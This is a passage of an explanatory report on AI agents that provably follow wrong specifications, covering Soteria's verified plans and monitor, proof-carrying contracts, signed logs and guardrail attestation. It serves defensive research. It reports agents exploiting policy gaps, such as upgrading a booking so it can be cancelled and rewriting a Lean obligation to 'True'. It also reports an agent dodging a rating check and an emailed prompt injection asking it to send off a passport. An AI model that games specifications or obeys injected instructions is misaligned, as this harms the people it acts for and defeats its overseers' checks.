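# Verified compliance with a wrong specification in deployed AI agents

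## Requirements, specifications and compliance

Verified compliance with a wrong specification occurs when an AI agent provably follows its rules, but the rules do not capture what the people who wrote them needed. The proof is sound, and harm still occurs because the rules allow it. Engineers have known this kind of failure in aircraft and spacecraft for decades. It has become pressing again because companies now let AI agents move money, change bookings and edit databases, and researchers now offer proofs that the agents stay within specified limits.

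### Agents, tool calls and boundaries

An LLM agent is a program built around a large language model that acts as well as writes. The model receives a task in ordinary language and a set of tools, which are functions in other software that do things like look up a reservation, issue a refund or send a payment. A tool call invokes one of these functions with particular arguments. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as an execution trace, a record of every tool it called, the arguments it passed and the results it got back. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, the model itself discovers and invokes the tools, and the standard recommends that a human be able to refuse a call. Nobody writes out the sequence of calls beforehand, which is a large part of agents' appeal and also the reason people want limits on them.

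A declared boundary is a written statement of the actions an agent may take. Such boundaries already exist in commerce. The payments news site PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) that Ant International had introduced a business account from which agents can move money under set permissions. The Agent Payments Protocol records a shopper's constraints and goals in a cryptographically signed "mandate" before the agent settles on a particular basket. A gate, which is a program between the agent and its tools, can compare each proposed call with the boundary and block any that violate it.

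For a machine to do the comparing, the boundary has to be exact. One of the airline rules that He and colleagues formalise is that an agent must check whether any flight on a reservation has already been flown before cancelling it. As a formula over the trace it becomes, slightly simplified:

∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

The formula requires that, for every call c that cancels a reservation, an earlier call c′ checked that none of that reservation's flights had been flown and returned "true". A program can determine whether a given trace satisfies this. But the formula refers only to calls and return values, not to the flights themselves. If the airline's database still lists a departed flight as scheduled, the check returns "true", the agent cancels the reservation, and the trace satisfies the formula.

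He and colleagues count an execution as successful only if the agent conforms to its specifications and the environment ends in the state the task intended. A language model drafts the specifications from the airline's policy document, and people then check clause by clause that each state-changing rule enforceable from the tool-call trace has a formula. This is a sensible way to translate the document into logic, but it does not check whether the document was right.

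### What a specification has to achieve

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", a 1997 paper by the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood what requirements meant. Their account of requirements starts from the world outside the computer.

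A requirement is what people need to be true in that world, whether or not anyone has written it down. A specification is the written or formal statement against which someone checks the system, and it can mention only what the system can sense or control. A domain assumption is a statement about the world that has to hold if the specification is to do its job. Zave and Jackson's condition ties the three together:

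W, S ⊢ R

Here W stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means "entails": anyone who grants W and S can deduce R, with no further knowledge of the world. (The letters vary. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E where W stands here.)

Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to rise to a floor and stop there. The controller has no direct access to the car's position, only a motor switch and a sensor at each floor, so its specification can only be something like "switch the motor on, wait for the floor's sensor, switch the motor off". Meeting the requirement also depends on two assumptions, that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor and that the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If both hold, the car halts a quarter of an inch short, which is near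 enough to meet the requirement. If wear lets the car travel 12 inches instead, it stops nearly four inches above the floor, even though the controller behaves exactly as before and any proof about its code still holds.

Jackson presents the separation as the purpose of a specification, because it lets programmers reason about the software without mentioning the customer's requirement or the properties of the environment. A proof is therefore not defective for leaving these out. But someone else still has to reason about the requirement and the environment, and a proof about the program is no evidence that they did it well.

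An agent that works under a declared boundary conforms if its actions satisfy the specification. The specification is valid if satisfying it, together with domain assumptions that are in fact true, secures the requirement. If the agent conforms and the specification is valid, the requirement holds. Conformance alone does not show whether the requirement holds. An invalid specification does not always cause immediate harm, since an agent can work under one for months without meeting a case that exposes the flaw.

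The same condition applies to systems that learn from data, where it is harder to meet. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) points out that a requirement can fail because of unrealistic domain assumptions even when the specification appears correct, and that many of these assumptions are implicit in learned systems. The braking logic in the paper's simulated car was ordinary deterministic code, but the car still failed to brake for some child pedestrians, who looked small to the detector.

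### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Textbooks have since used the accident to illustrate the difference between conformance and validity, but the details are more complicated than the textbook version.

An A320 slows down on the ground with spoilers (panels that rise from the wings), engine thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Fully raising the spoilers or deploying the reversers in the air would be dangerous, so the aircraft's automatic systems allowed either only on evidence that the plane had landed. According to the Polish investigators' report (transcription hosted by the University of Bielefeld, 1996), the reversers would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed. The spoilers would fully rise only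 if the same condition was met or wheel speed was above 72 knots at both main gears. The crew could not override these conditions.

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in about 20 knots fast, with a strong tailwind. They banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway and the nose gear followed, but the left gear touched down nine seconds after the right, at 1,525 metres. In the meantime the pilot was trying to brake, but the automatic systems kept the spoilers and reversers locked, as their rules required. When the lock released, 1,275 of the runway's 2,800 metres remained, and the plane ran off the end at 72 knots.

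In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement was that the braking devices work once the plane has landed and not before. The specification for the reversers was to release them when both shock absorbers are compressed. This met the requirement only on the assumption that a plane that has landed compresses both, which was false for nine seconds. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, suggests the faulty assumption was instead that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway, which fails when tyres slide on water. The official rules are more complicated, and wheel speed played no part in the rule for the reversers. On either account, the fault lay in an assumption about the world. O'Reilly's *Safety requirements*, an extract from the textbook *Software Engineering*, gives the usual verdict that "the software worked, but the system failed," because the program had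 no errors but its specification was incomplete.

The investigators instead named the crew's decisions and actions as the cause, and listed the design of the braking logic as a factor that affected them. The crew could still have abandoned the landing. Peter Ladkin adds in his notes to the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* that, at that ground speed and with standing water, the aircraft needed more runway than was available. The Warsaw accident leaves little doubt that software can conform to an invalid specification during a fatal accident, but it is weak evidence that the specification alone caused the deaths.

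### A payments agent

A simpler case will serve for the rest of the discussion. An account holder lets an agent pay bills. The declared boundary has two clauses: the agent may pay only payees already in the account's history, and at most 500 euros each time. The requirement is that the agent pay only what the account holder owes or has agreed to pay. Writing H for the set of payees in the history:

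S: for every payment p, payee(p) ∈ H and amount(p) ≤ €500

R: for every payment p, the account holder owes p or has agreed to p

Suppose an electrician's invoice for 450 euros was paid from the account in March. In June the same invoice arrives again and the agent pays it, although the account holder owes nothing. The payee is known and the amount is under the limit, so the gate lets the payment through, and a proof that the agent kept to its boundary would be correct. Such a payment is a gap action, an action that the declared boundary allows but the requirement forbids.

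The boundary also blocks some harmless payments. A plumber who has never worked for the account holder sends a genuine bill for 180 euros, and the gate blocks it because the plumber is not in the history. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that a policy can exclude safe calls or leave safety gaps even when it is enforced correctly. The account holder will learn of the blocked bill when the plumber complains, but the electrician, if he is careless or dishonest, will not report the second payment, which may go unnoticed until someone reads the statement. Blocking the plumber's bill does not breach the requirement, which covers only what the agent must not pay, but the inconvenience tempts people to loosen the boundary.

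This boundary is valid only if, roughly, the account holder owes or has agreed to every payment of up to 500 euros to someone the account has paid before. That assumption looks absurd when written out, and few people would agree to it, but they adopt it without noticing when they write the two clauses.

The obvious repair is to put "owed" into the boundary itself, but the gate can read a payee's name and an amount, not whether the money is owed. Banks have the same difficulty. PYMNTS reported in *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Similarly, according to the outlet's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), an agent can stay within a corporate card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. A gate that also required a matching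 purchase order would catch many duplicate invoices, but it would add the assumption that the purchase orders are correct. Some of the vagueness is in the requirement itself. Jackson remarked that even "payment" has different meanings for different speakers, and "agreed to pay" is surely no more precise.

### The argument

How much, then, should a proof of compliance reassure the account holder? The case for modest reassurance runs as follows.

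1. A check of compliance, whether by formal proof or by cryptographic evidence, establishes conformance only.
2. The boundaries that people declare for agents are often wrong.
3. Wrong specifications cause a substantial share of system failures.
4. Capable agents find the gaps in a specification.

Conclusion: proof of compliance alone warrants only limited confidence that the requirement will hold.

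The first premise follows almost from the definitions, and people who build such checks tend to describe them this way. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes certificates showing that an action, such as approving an invoice, meets a stated formal specification. (The title's "validity" is closer to what this report calls conformance.) *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a scheme that lets a user verify that the declared guardrail ran before a response came out. This helps against a developer who skips the guardrail, but not if the guardrail itself is bad.

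The second and third premises are claims about frequency, which plausible stories cannot settle. On the second, *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for monitoring agents, says that writing a realistic policy "can be tedious and error-prone", but that does not measure how often errors occur. Older systems provide a longer record for the third. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson found that in most of the cases she knew, the components had operated according to their specifications but their combined behaviour was disastrous. Evidence from spacecraft may not apply to software that pays invoices.

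The fourth premise distinguishes agents from lifts and landing gear. A lift controller does not look for ways around its specification. If agents did not either, a gap in the payments boundary would matter only when a duplicate invoice happened to arrive. But an agent that searches for any permitted way to finish its task may find the gap far more often than it would by chance, and a gate that checks only the boundary will approve the call each time.

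The proof still has some value, which is why the conclusion uses the word "limited". If the gate is in place and the proof is correct, the agent cannot send 5,000 euros to a stranger.

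## What a formal check of an agent's actions proves

Even without a proof, a gate can stop the payments agent from sending 5,000 euros to a stranger. Proofs become useful when the rules cover whole sequences of calls, or when a call has several possible outcomes that must all be acceptable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce limits on agents. Among the systems it covers, AgentSpec checks each action against rules at runtime, Agent-C steers the model away from forbidden calls as it generates them, and VeriGuard verifies a policy in advance and then uses it as a gate. Soteria and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* offer more ambitious proofs, and both state their assumptions clearly enough to show what the proofs don't cover.

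### From an airline's rule to a rejected plan

Soteria's airline policy requires an agent to check for flown flights before it cancels a reservation. It also limits which reservations the agent may cancel at all. A reservation qualifies if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled a flight, if the cabin is business class or if the customer has insurance. He and colleagues turn this into a condition on the trace, slightly simplified here:

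∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : Lookup. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ (c′.cabin = business ∨ c′.insurance = yes ∨ (∃ d : HoursSinceBooking. d ≺ c ∧ d.result ≤ 24) ∨ (∃ e : NoneCancelled. e ≺ c ∧ e.result = false))

So every cancellation must come after a lookup of the same reservation. Either that lookup must show business class or insurance, or another earlier call must establish one of the remaining grounds. Each tool also has its own contract, which sets requirements for its inputs and guarantees for its output. For example, a payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number.

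When a customer asks to cancel a reservation, the language model first writes a plan in a small programming language. Soteria treats the plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the work and whose edges are tool calls. A guard is a yes-or-no condition on the data collected so far that determines whether the agent may take an edge. In the paper's example, the plan looks up the reservation and computes how long ago the customer booked it. The plan cancels the reservation if that was 24 hours ago or less and declines otherwise, but it never checks whether the customer has already flown.

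To find the omission before the agent acts, Soteria translates the plan into verification conditions, which are logical statements that, if all true, guarantee the plan is correct, and passes them to Dafny, an automatic program verifier. For each stage of the plan, the translation keeps a formula that describes every value the plan's variables could have there. It also keeps a numbered log of calls that exists only in the proof, so that "earlier than" becomes a comparison of two numbers and "there is a call" becomes a claim about a log entry. Dafny must then prove that every call meets its tool's input conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck halfway and that the policy formulas hold wherever the plan can end.

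The cancellation plan cannot get stuck, since every booking is either at most 24 hours old or older. But on the path that cancels, the log contains a cancellation and no check for flown flights, so the formula that requires this check before cancelling is false and Dafny reports an error. Soteria returns the failed formula to the model, which repairs the plan and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 rounds of planning ended in a plan that passed.

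Such a proof covers far more than a test run because it holds on every path through the plan and for every result that the tool contracts allow. It can also cover future obligations, such as one rule's requirement that an agent read a file back after writing it. A gate that judges one call at a time cannot enforce this rule by blocking the write.

The agent does not have to follow its plan. In the experiments it sees the plan as a list of remaining steps and may call something else, and sometimes it works from a plan that never fully passed verification. Soteria therefore puts a monitor in front of the tools. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor provisionally adds it to the trace, evaluates the formulas and blocks the call if one fails. This requires only a search through the list of past calls, not theorem proving. If a tool returns a result that its contract excludes, Soteria aborts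 the run, because the proof relied on that contract.

### What 100 per cent conformance means

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 from an airline benchmark, 114 from a retail benchmark and 43 from Toolathlon, which has longer jobs involving files and documents. Every run with Soteria conformed to the specifications. The four alternatives they tried reached at most 93 per cent conformance on any benchmark with any model.

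The 100 per cent conformance figure shows that the monitor works as designed, but it doesn't show that the formulas were well chosen. A run conforms if it violates none of the formulas, and the monitor blocks any call that would violate one, so badly chosen formulas would have produced the same figure. The paper's ablation supports this reading. On the airline tasks, verified plans without the monitor gave 80 per cent conformance for GPT-5.4-mini and 58 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and the monitor raised both to 100. All 98 formulas also begin with "for every call", so an agent that never calls a tool satisfies them all.

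Task success, which also requires the intended outcome, is the harder test:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 35.1% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 56.1% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

With Opus, the best alternative to Soteria reached 56.0 per cent on the airline tasks and 46.5 per cent on the retail tasks, so Soteria's gain is large. The gain is less certain with GPT-5.4-mini. When the researchers repeated the airline tests five times with that model, allowing only three attempts at each plan, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec 48.0, with overlapping confidence intervals. Newer models would presumably do better on these tasks, but conformance cannot rise any further.

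Soteria's plan seems to help with a weakness of gates by giving a blocked agent something to do next. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a gate blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

He and colleagues checked the model's draft formulas themselves, and the whole effort took a few hours per benchmark. No airline or shop approved the result, since the businesses exist only in the benchmarks. The researchers also report that they corrected mis-encoded formulas and added more while auditing the results, so some errors survived the first review and were found only after agents had run. This suggests that a few hours' review can't be relied on to catch every error in a policy that nobody has yet tried out.

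### A proof with every call

Most of Soteria's rules restrict the order and arguments of calls. Someone has to judge whether obeying all the rules prevents harm to the customer and the airline. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the parties instead write down what must stay true, and the agent has to prove that each call will keep it true.

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in 1997 for running programs from untrusted sources. The producer supplies a proof of safety with the program, and the recipient checks the proof before running it. Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is mechanical, so the recipient doesn't need the producer's skill or have to trust the producer.

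In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses, which must hold at every instant:

- spent ≤ €2,000
- passport recipients ⊆ {consulate}
- rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h

"Spent" means money committed, including fees. The "expert" that rates the hotels is a language model with a fixed prompt, which judges them from photos and reviews. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. The agent runs inside the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools. If the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family again. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

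Each tool comes with a model, written D(i, s, s′), which lists the states s′ that the system may pass through when the agent calls the tool with input i in state s. The model may include states that never occur, but it must not leave out any that do. From the clauses, which together form a condition C, and the model, the Airlock derives the statement that the agent has to prove. Leaving aside changes that happen while the agent is working on its proof, the obligation is:

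For every active state s that matches what the agent can see and satisfies C, there is some s′ with D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C.

The second half, which requires every outcome to satisfy C, is the main test. The first half requires the model to list at least one outcome for the call. Otherwise, "every outcome satisfies C" would be trivially true for a call with no listed outcomes, and the Airlock would let it through.

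Suppose the agent wants to book Hotel Aurora for 900 euros. It has spent nothing so far, and the expert has rated the hotel 8. The booking tool caps the charge at the stated amount, so spending cannot exceed 900 euros. The rating is high enough, and the booking does not involve the passport. The proof takes one line of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A simpler gate might enforce the budget by limiting each night to 600 euros. That would also be safe, but it would block the Aurora even if the other two nights cost only 500 euros each.

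The agent in the paper is dishonest. It first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, without getting the hotel rated. The statement it would need to prove is false, so no proof passes the checker. The expert then gives the hotel a 5, and when the agent asks again, it gets the same 5 from the record. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unapproved address, and that call also fails because the agent has no proof. The Airlock does not have to detect the commission or recognise the email as an attack to block these calls.

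The checker has to write the statement to be proved. If the agent could supply its own version, it could change the notation so that a demanding obligation became "True", which is easy to prove. According to the paper, agents have already exploited a Lean submission system this way.

The main theorem is that, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits, the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes. It rests on four assumptions:

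- **Sound checking.** The proof checker accepts only true statements.
- **Coverage.** The tool models include every state that the real tools can reach, including changes that other people or services cause during a call.
- **Initialisation and control.** The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and the Airlock's own routine, which runs between calls, preserves them.
- **Execution integrity.** The Airlock follows its algorithm, so that each call runs only after the checker has accepted a proof about that very call.

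The proof of the theorem is an induction over the operations. The contract starts in a compliant state. Each later call comes with a proof that the checker has accepted. That proof is valid because the checker is sound, and it concerns the state the call starts from because the Airlock follows its algorithm. By coverage, it applies to every state the call passes through, so the next operation also starts in a compliant state. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, so the theorem holds whether the agent is malicious or just makes mistakes.

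### From the records to the world

The clauses are about states, and a state is a set of records. A record of 1,900 euros spent is little comfort if a hotel has charged 2,300. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* deals with this openly and cites Zave and Jackson for the distinction. It adds two conditions. Fidelity requires the records to remain a valid description of the world throughout. Adequacy requires that any world which compliant records validly describe is a safe one:

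ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

Here w is the state of the world, and ρ(w, s) means that the records s validly describe w. Safe is a formal statement of the protection the parties want. If both conditions and the first four assumptions hold, the theorem extends from the records to the world.

The budget shows how well this can work. Before the Airlock sends a payment instruction, it enters the maximum amount in a ledger and never lowers that entry. The payment provider promises not to charge more than each instruction allows. No charge can then exceed its ledger entry, so total charges cannot exceed the ledger's total, which the clause keeps within 2,000 euros. This holds even for charges that arrive after the contract has closed. The guarantee still depends on the payment provider keeping its promise, and the family knows whom to blame if it doesn't.

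The paper also assumes isolation, meaning that the agent can affect the system only through calls that the Airlock admits, so that the guarantee holds for any agent. An agent with its own login to the payment account could spend money without proving anything.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* recommends that the parties record, before signing, who is responsible for each remaining assumption and on what evidence. The assignments it gives are examples. He et al. state Soteria's technical assumptions without assigning them to anyone, so the entries for Soteria below are based on who does the work.

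| System | Assumption | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Soteria | The formulas express the policy | The people who review them, in the experiments the researchers |
| Soteria | Tools behave as their contracts state | The tools' developers, though Soteria aborts if it sees a result that breaks a contract |
| Soteria | Dafny and the monitor work, and no call bypasses the monitor | Whoever deploys the agent |
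| Airlock | The proof checker is sound | The checker's developers, and a second independent checker reduces the risk |
| Airlock | The tool models cover what can happen | The tools' developers and the services behind them |
| Airlock | The Airlock runs as specified and isolates the agent | The Airlock's provider |
| Airlock | The records describe the world | The payment provider, the hotel and other services, each for its own part |
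| Airlock | The clauses protect what the parties care about | The parties, who accept the risk that they left something out |

The next section takes up how someone at a distance can check which program is running.

### A hotel rated 8

Suppose the Aurora turns out to be wrong for the family. It is a nice place for couples, but it is on the fourth floor without a lift, and the family has a toddler and a pushchair. The expert gave it an 8 based on good photos and warm reviews.

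The agent's proof was correct, and the main theorem still holds. The record is also faithful, provided that "rating 8" means only that the agreed model returned an 8 on the agreed evidence. Whether the contract is adequate depends on how the parties defined Safe. If Safe means that every booked hotel suits the family, the contract is inadequate and the theorem about the world does not apply. The parties can always get a complete proof of safety by choosing a weak enough definition. For example, if Safe means that the agreed model gave every booked hotel at least a 7, the contract is trivially adequate and every theorem applies, even though the family has to carry a pushchair up four flights of stairs.

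The paper acknowledges that someone could write a hotel description to win a favourable rating. It suggests testing the expert on borderline and adversarial examples, fixing what evidence it sees and limiting repeated requests. Recording the rating stops the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a favourable answer, but it also preserves a mistaken rating of 8 unless the contract specifies when new evidence allows a new rating.

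The three clauses therefore deserve different amounts of confidence, even though the same theorem covers them all. The passport clause is almost identical to the requirement, because the Airlock holds the passport and controls where it goes. The budget clause depends on the payment provider keeping a promise. The rating clause replaces what the family wants with a number that correlates with it, and no proof about the number can show how strong that correlation is.

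The contract's formal goal also has a gap. It requires a booked hotel on each of the three nights and a granted visa, but does not specify a town. Three well-rated hotels in three different countries would satisfy it, and the Airlock would pay the agency. The contract is a teaching example that nobody would sign as it stands, but the omission is easy to miss because the formula looks complete.

Soteria's formulas have similar gaps. In one run described in the paper, an agent without any guardrail was asked to cancel two reservations. It upgraded one of them to business class, which made the reservation eligible, and then cancelled both. He and colleagues call the upgrade "an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit". They point out that Soteria's monitor would have blocked the cancellation until the agent had checked for flown flights. But the eligibility formula requires only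 that some earlier lookup showed business class. An agent that paid for the upgrade with a card from the customer's profile, looked the reservation up again, confirmed that no flight had been flown and then cancelled would satisfy all the published formulas. The benchmark's grader gave the original run full marks, so the people who set the task and the people who formalised its policy seem to have disagreed about what was required.

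Other formulas are looser than the policy sentences they represent. The policy awards 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in either case, so two passengers on a delayed flight could receive 200 dollars instead of 100. The eligibility formula also accepts any insured booking, although one of the paper's own plans requires a health or weather reason as well. A checker cannot detect these defects. As Dantas and colleagues observe, an unsafe plan can pass verification against a wrong formula.

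Soteria's formulas range over the calls in the current trace, so when the agent handled the electrician's duplicate invoice in June, they could not refer to the March payment unless the agent had looked up the account's history. In a proof-carrying contract, the parties could include past invoices in the state and forbid paying the same invoice number twice. This would catch the duplicate only if someone had thought of duplicates when writing the contract and the electrician had reused the invoice number.

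### The replies to the problem of wrong contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* acknowledges that enforcement cannot repair a badly written agreement. Its example is a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match, so every call could pass and the trip could still be unusable. The paper's main reply is that many agreements concern recurring business such as payments, bookings and access to documents, so people can reuse work that others have already checked. Reviewed templates would supply familiar clauses, and reusable "capability modules" would supply tools together with their models and proofs that those models are accurate. The paper also suggests software that drafts clauses and looks for unwelcome outcomes they permit. This is a way of testing a specification, like the others discussed later.

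Templates seem the more relevant of the first two. If a thousand families use the same travel contract, someone will eventually discover that it omits a town, and the next family will benefit. A template helps less with details particular to one family, such as the pushchair. Modules can establish that a payment tool's ledger covers every charge, so new contracts don't have to prove it again. But the paper states that each contract must still supply its own argument for adequacy, and that is where a wrong contract fails, even if all its modules are correct.

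How well this works in practice is unknown. The researchers have checked their theorems in Lean but have not measured whether people can write contracts that capture what they want, or whether agents can find the proofs in time. They say such an evaluation should include adversarial cases that comply with the contract but miss its purpose.

He and colleagues hope better automatic translation will reduce the manual effort of writing specifications. Systems like Soteria would then take less work to set up, but people auditing the results found the mis-encoded formulas.

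## What cryptographic evidence of compliance proves

Soteria and the Airlock help people who control the computer an agent runs on, or who trust whoever controls it. Many people who depend on agents do neither. Suppose the account holder in the payments example rents the bill-paying agent from a company. The company may well have a gate that enforces both clauses of the boundary, but neither the account holder nor the bank that carries out the payments can look inside the company's servers. Cryptographic evidence lets them check some of the company's claims themselves.

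What cryptographic evidence proves depends on the mechanism. The simplest kind shows that a record is genuine, and the most ambitious shows that a particular payment satisfied a stated rule. An agent could produce all of this evidence and still pay the electrician's duplicate invoice.

### Signed records

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody without the secret key can produce one for a new message. If the company's software signs each payment record, outsiders can't forge one. A hash chain makes later edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and each record in the chain contains the hash of the record before it. Altering the March record changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next record.

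In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) develop a stricter version for firms under financial supervision. A gateway signs each decision to allow or deny an action, a separate component carries out the allowed actions, and a recorder signs and chains the events. A checker accepts a run only if a valid permission precedes every action with outside effects and no such action follows a denial. In a prototype, this added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal run.

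The checker can examine only what is in the log, so the guarantee assumes that every outside effect has an entry. Cryptography cannot ensure this, so Rhodes and Kang treat it as a fact about the deployment, with its own probability of failure. They reduce the risk by letting only the component that carries out actions hold the passwords those actions require.

A signed log is also the company's account of its own conduct. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares it to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, as opposed to a sealed flight recorder. If the company swaps the model or disables a safety filter, the altered software can keep signing records that look normal.

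Signatures can also record the user's consent, as in the Agent Payments Protocol's mandates. Since version 0.2, released in April 2026, a shopper can sign a mandate and leave, and the agent later signs the final purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment credential's issuer check that the purchase is within the mandate's limits. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) lists this check among the protocol's security requirements and adds that the check does not assume the limits match what the user intended. An account holder who signs "known payees, at most 500 euros each" has authorised the duplicate payment along with the legitimate ones.

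### Binding an agent to its tools

An agent can change after someone has approved it. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives the example of an agent certified to write and test code that picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Under ordinary schemes its credentials remain valid. Zhou's certificates instead contain a hash of the agent's complete tool list, including each tool's version and permissions. Before granting access, a verifier computes the hash of the current list and compares:

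access only if H(tools now) = H(tools certified)

The basic check takes about 97 microseconds. Companies that don't want to reveal their tools to each other can use a version in which the agent proves it holds a valid certificate while hiding parts of it. This proof takes about 13.8 milliseconds to verify.

The hash covers the source code of an open-source tool, but only the public description (name, version and interface) of a closed-source one. A supplier could therefore change a closed-source program without changing its hash. A bank's payment service would presumably be closed-source.

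The hash deliberately leaves out the agent's instructions, memory and conversations, which change all the time. So the certificate limits which actions an agent can take, but doesn't affect which of them it chooses. The payments agent uses the same authorised tool to pay the electrician's invoice in March and the duplicate in June. A valid certificate also doesn't show that the agent is running the model named in it. Zhou writes that "signing proves attribution, not computational fidelity", so a compromised agent can run some other model and sign the result.

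### Proof that a guardrail ran

Hardware attestation is used to check which program is running. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The hardware computes a hash of the program loaded into the enclave and signs the hash with a key that the program's owner doesn't control.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* applies this to agents that developers offer as online services, such as a bot on Telegram. In its threat model, a developer advertises a well-known guardrail but skips it, misconfigures it or quietly replaces it with a weaker one. Users can't inspect the service, since the developer wants to keep the agent's prompts and other workings private, and there may be no auditor whom everyone trusts. The scheme makes no attempt to hide conversations from the developer. It works as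 follows:

1. The developer places the guardrail inside an open-source wrapper program, *f*, which passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through it.
2. The enclave loads *f*, and the hardware records a measurement *m*, which is a hash of that program.
3. Only then does *f* load the private agent, so the agent's contents do not enter into *m*.
4. A user sends a message *x*, and the guarded agent produces a response *r*. The enclave returns a signed document containing *m* and the value *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
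5. The user works out from the public source code what *m* should be, recomputes *d* and checks the signature against the hardware platform's published certificate.

If everything matches, the user knows that *f* ran unmodified and that *r* was its output for *x*. In the researchers' tests, verification detected every change to a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a byte of the signed document (100 trials) and the response shown to the user (100 trials).

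The system was built on Amazon's cloud for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model. Guardrail checks and responses took 25 to 38 per cent longer inside an enclave than outside one. Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server capable of running the agent, mainly because the enclave has to hold the entire system in memory. This may be a reasonable price for a service that advises people on their savings.

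The researchers say nobody should advertise the result as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, the content filter Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples in their test, and the attestation would have been just as valid for the 46 per cent it missed. The guardrail has to be open source, so a malicious developer can study it and build an agent that evades it. A bug in the wrapper might also let the private agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail, so the researchers suggest restricting the private part to text prompts. They sensibly advise users to insist on guardrails that the wider community regards as best practice, but someone else still has to establish how good those guardrails are.

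Two details of the experiments further limit what the attestation proves. Llama Guard ran on an outside service that the wrapper called over the internet, so the attestation covered the code that made the call but not the model itself. In the Telegram demonstration, the signed value included the response but not the question, so someone who receives a forwarded answer can confirm that it came through the guardrail but can't verify what the bot was asked.

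Users must also trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. Sokolov acknowledges that attestation shifts trust to the hardware vendor but doesn't remove the need for it. In an experiment, Sokolov tied an agent's action record to the measured state of a machine. The system detected a substituted model fingerprint, a replayed attestation and a forged outcome, but the experiment used an emulated security chip, so it showed only that the protocol works.

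A measurement is also useless to someone who doesn't know which program it belongs to. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a remedy for companies that keep their code secret. An auditor inspects the program and publishes its hash with the findings, and attestation then ties each output to the audited program. If the auditor has checked that the payments gate enforces its two clauses, the account holder can be confident that a correct gate examined and approved the duplicate invoice.

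### A payment as a polynomial

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It can certify the payment itself instead of the program that handled it, and many such proofs need no trust in a hardware maker. But the rule first has to become arithmetic. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, by Murdoch Gabbay, gives a compact translation in which every statement gets a score, and a score of zero means that the statement is valid:

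| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| s = t | (s − t)² |
| A and B | score of A + score of B |
| A or B | score of A × score of B |
| A number is within a range | 0 if it is, 1 if not |

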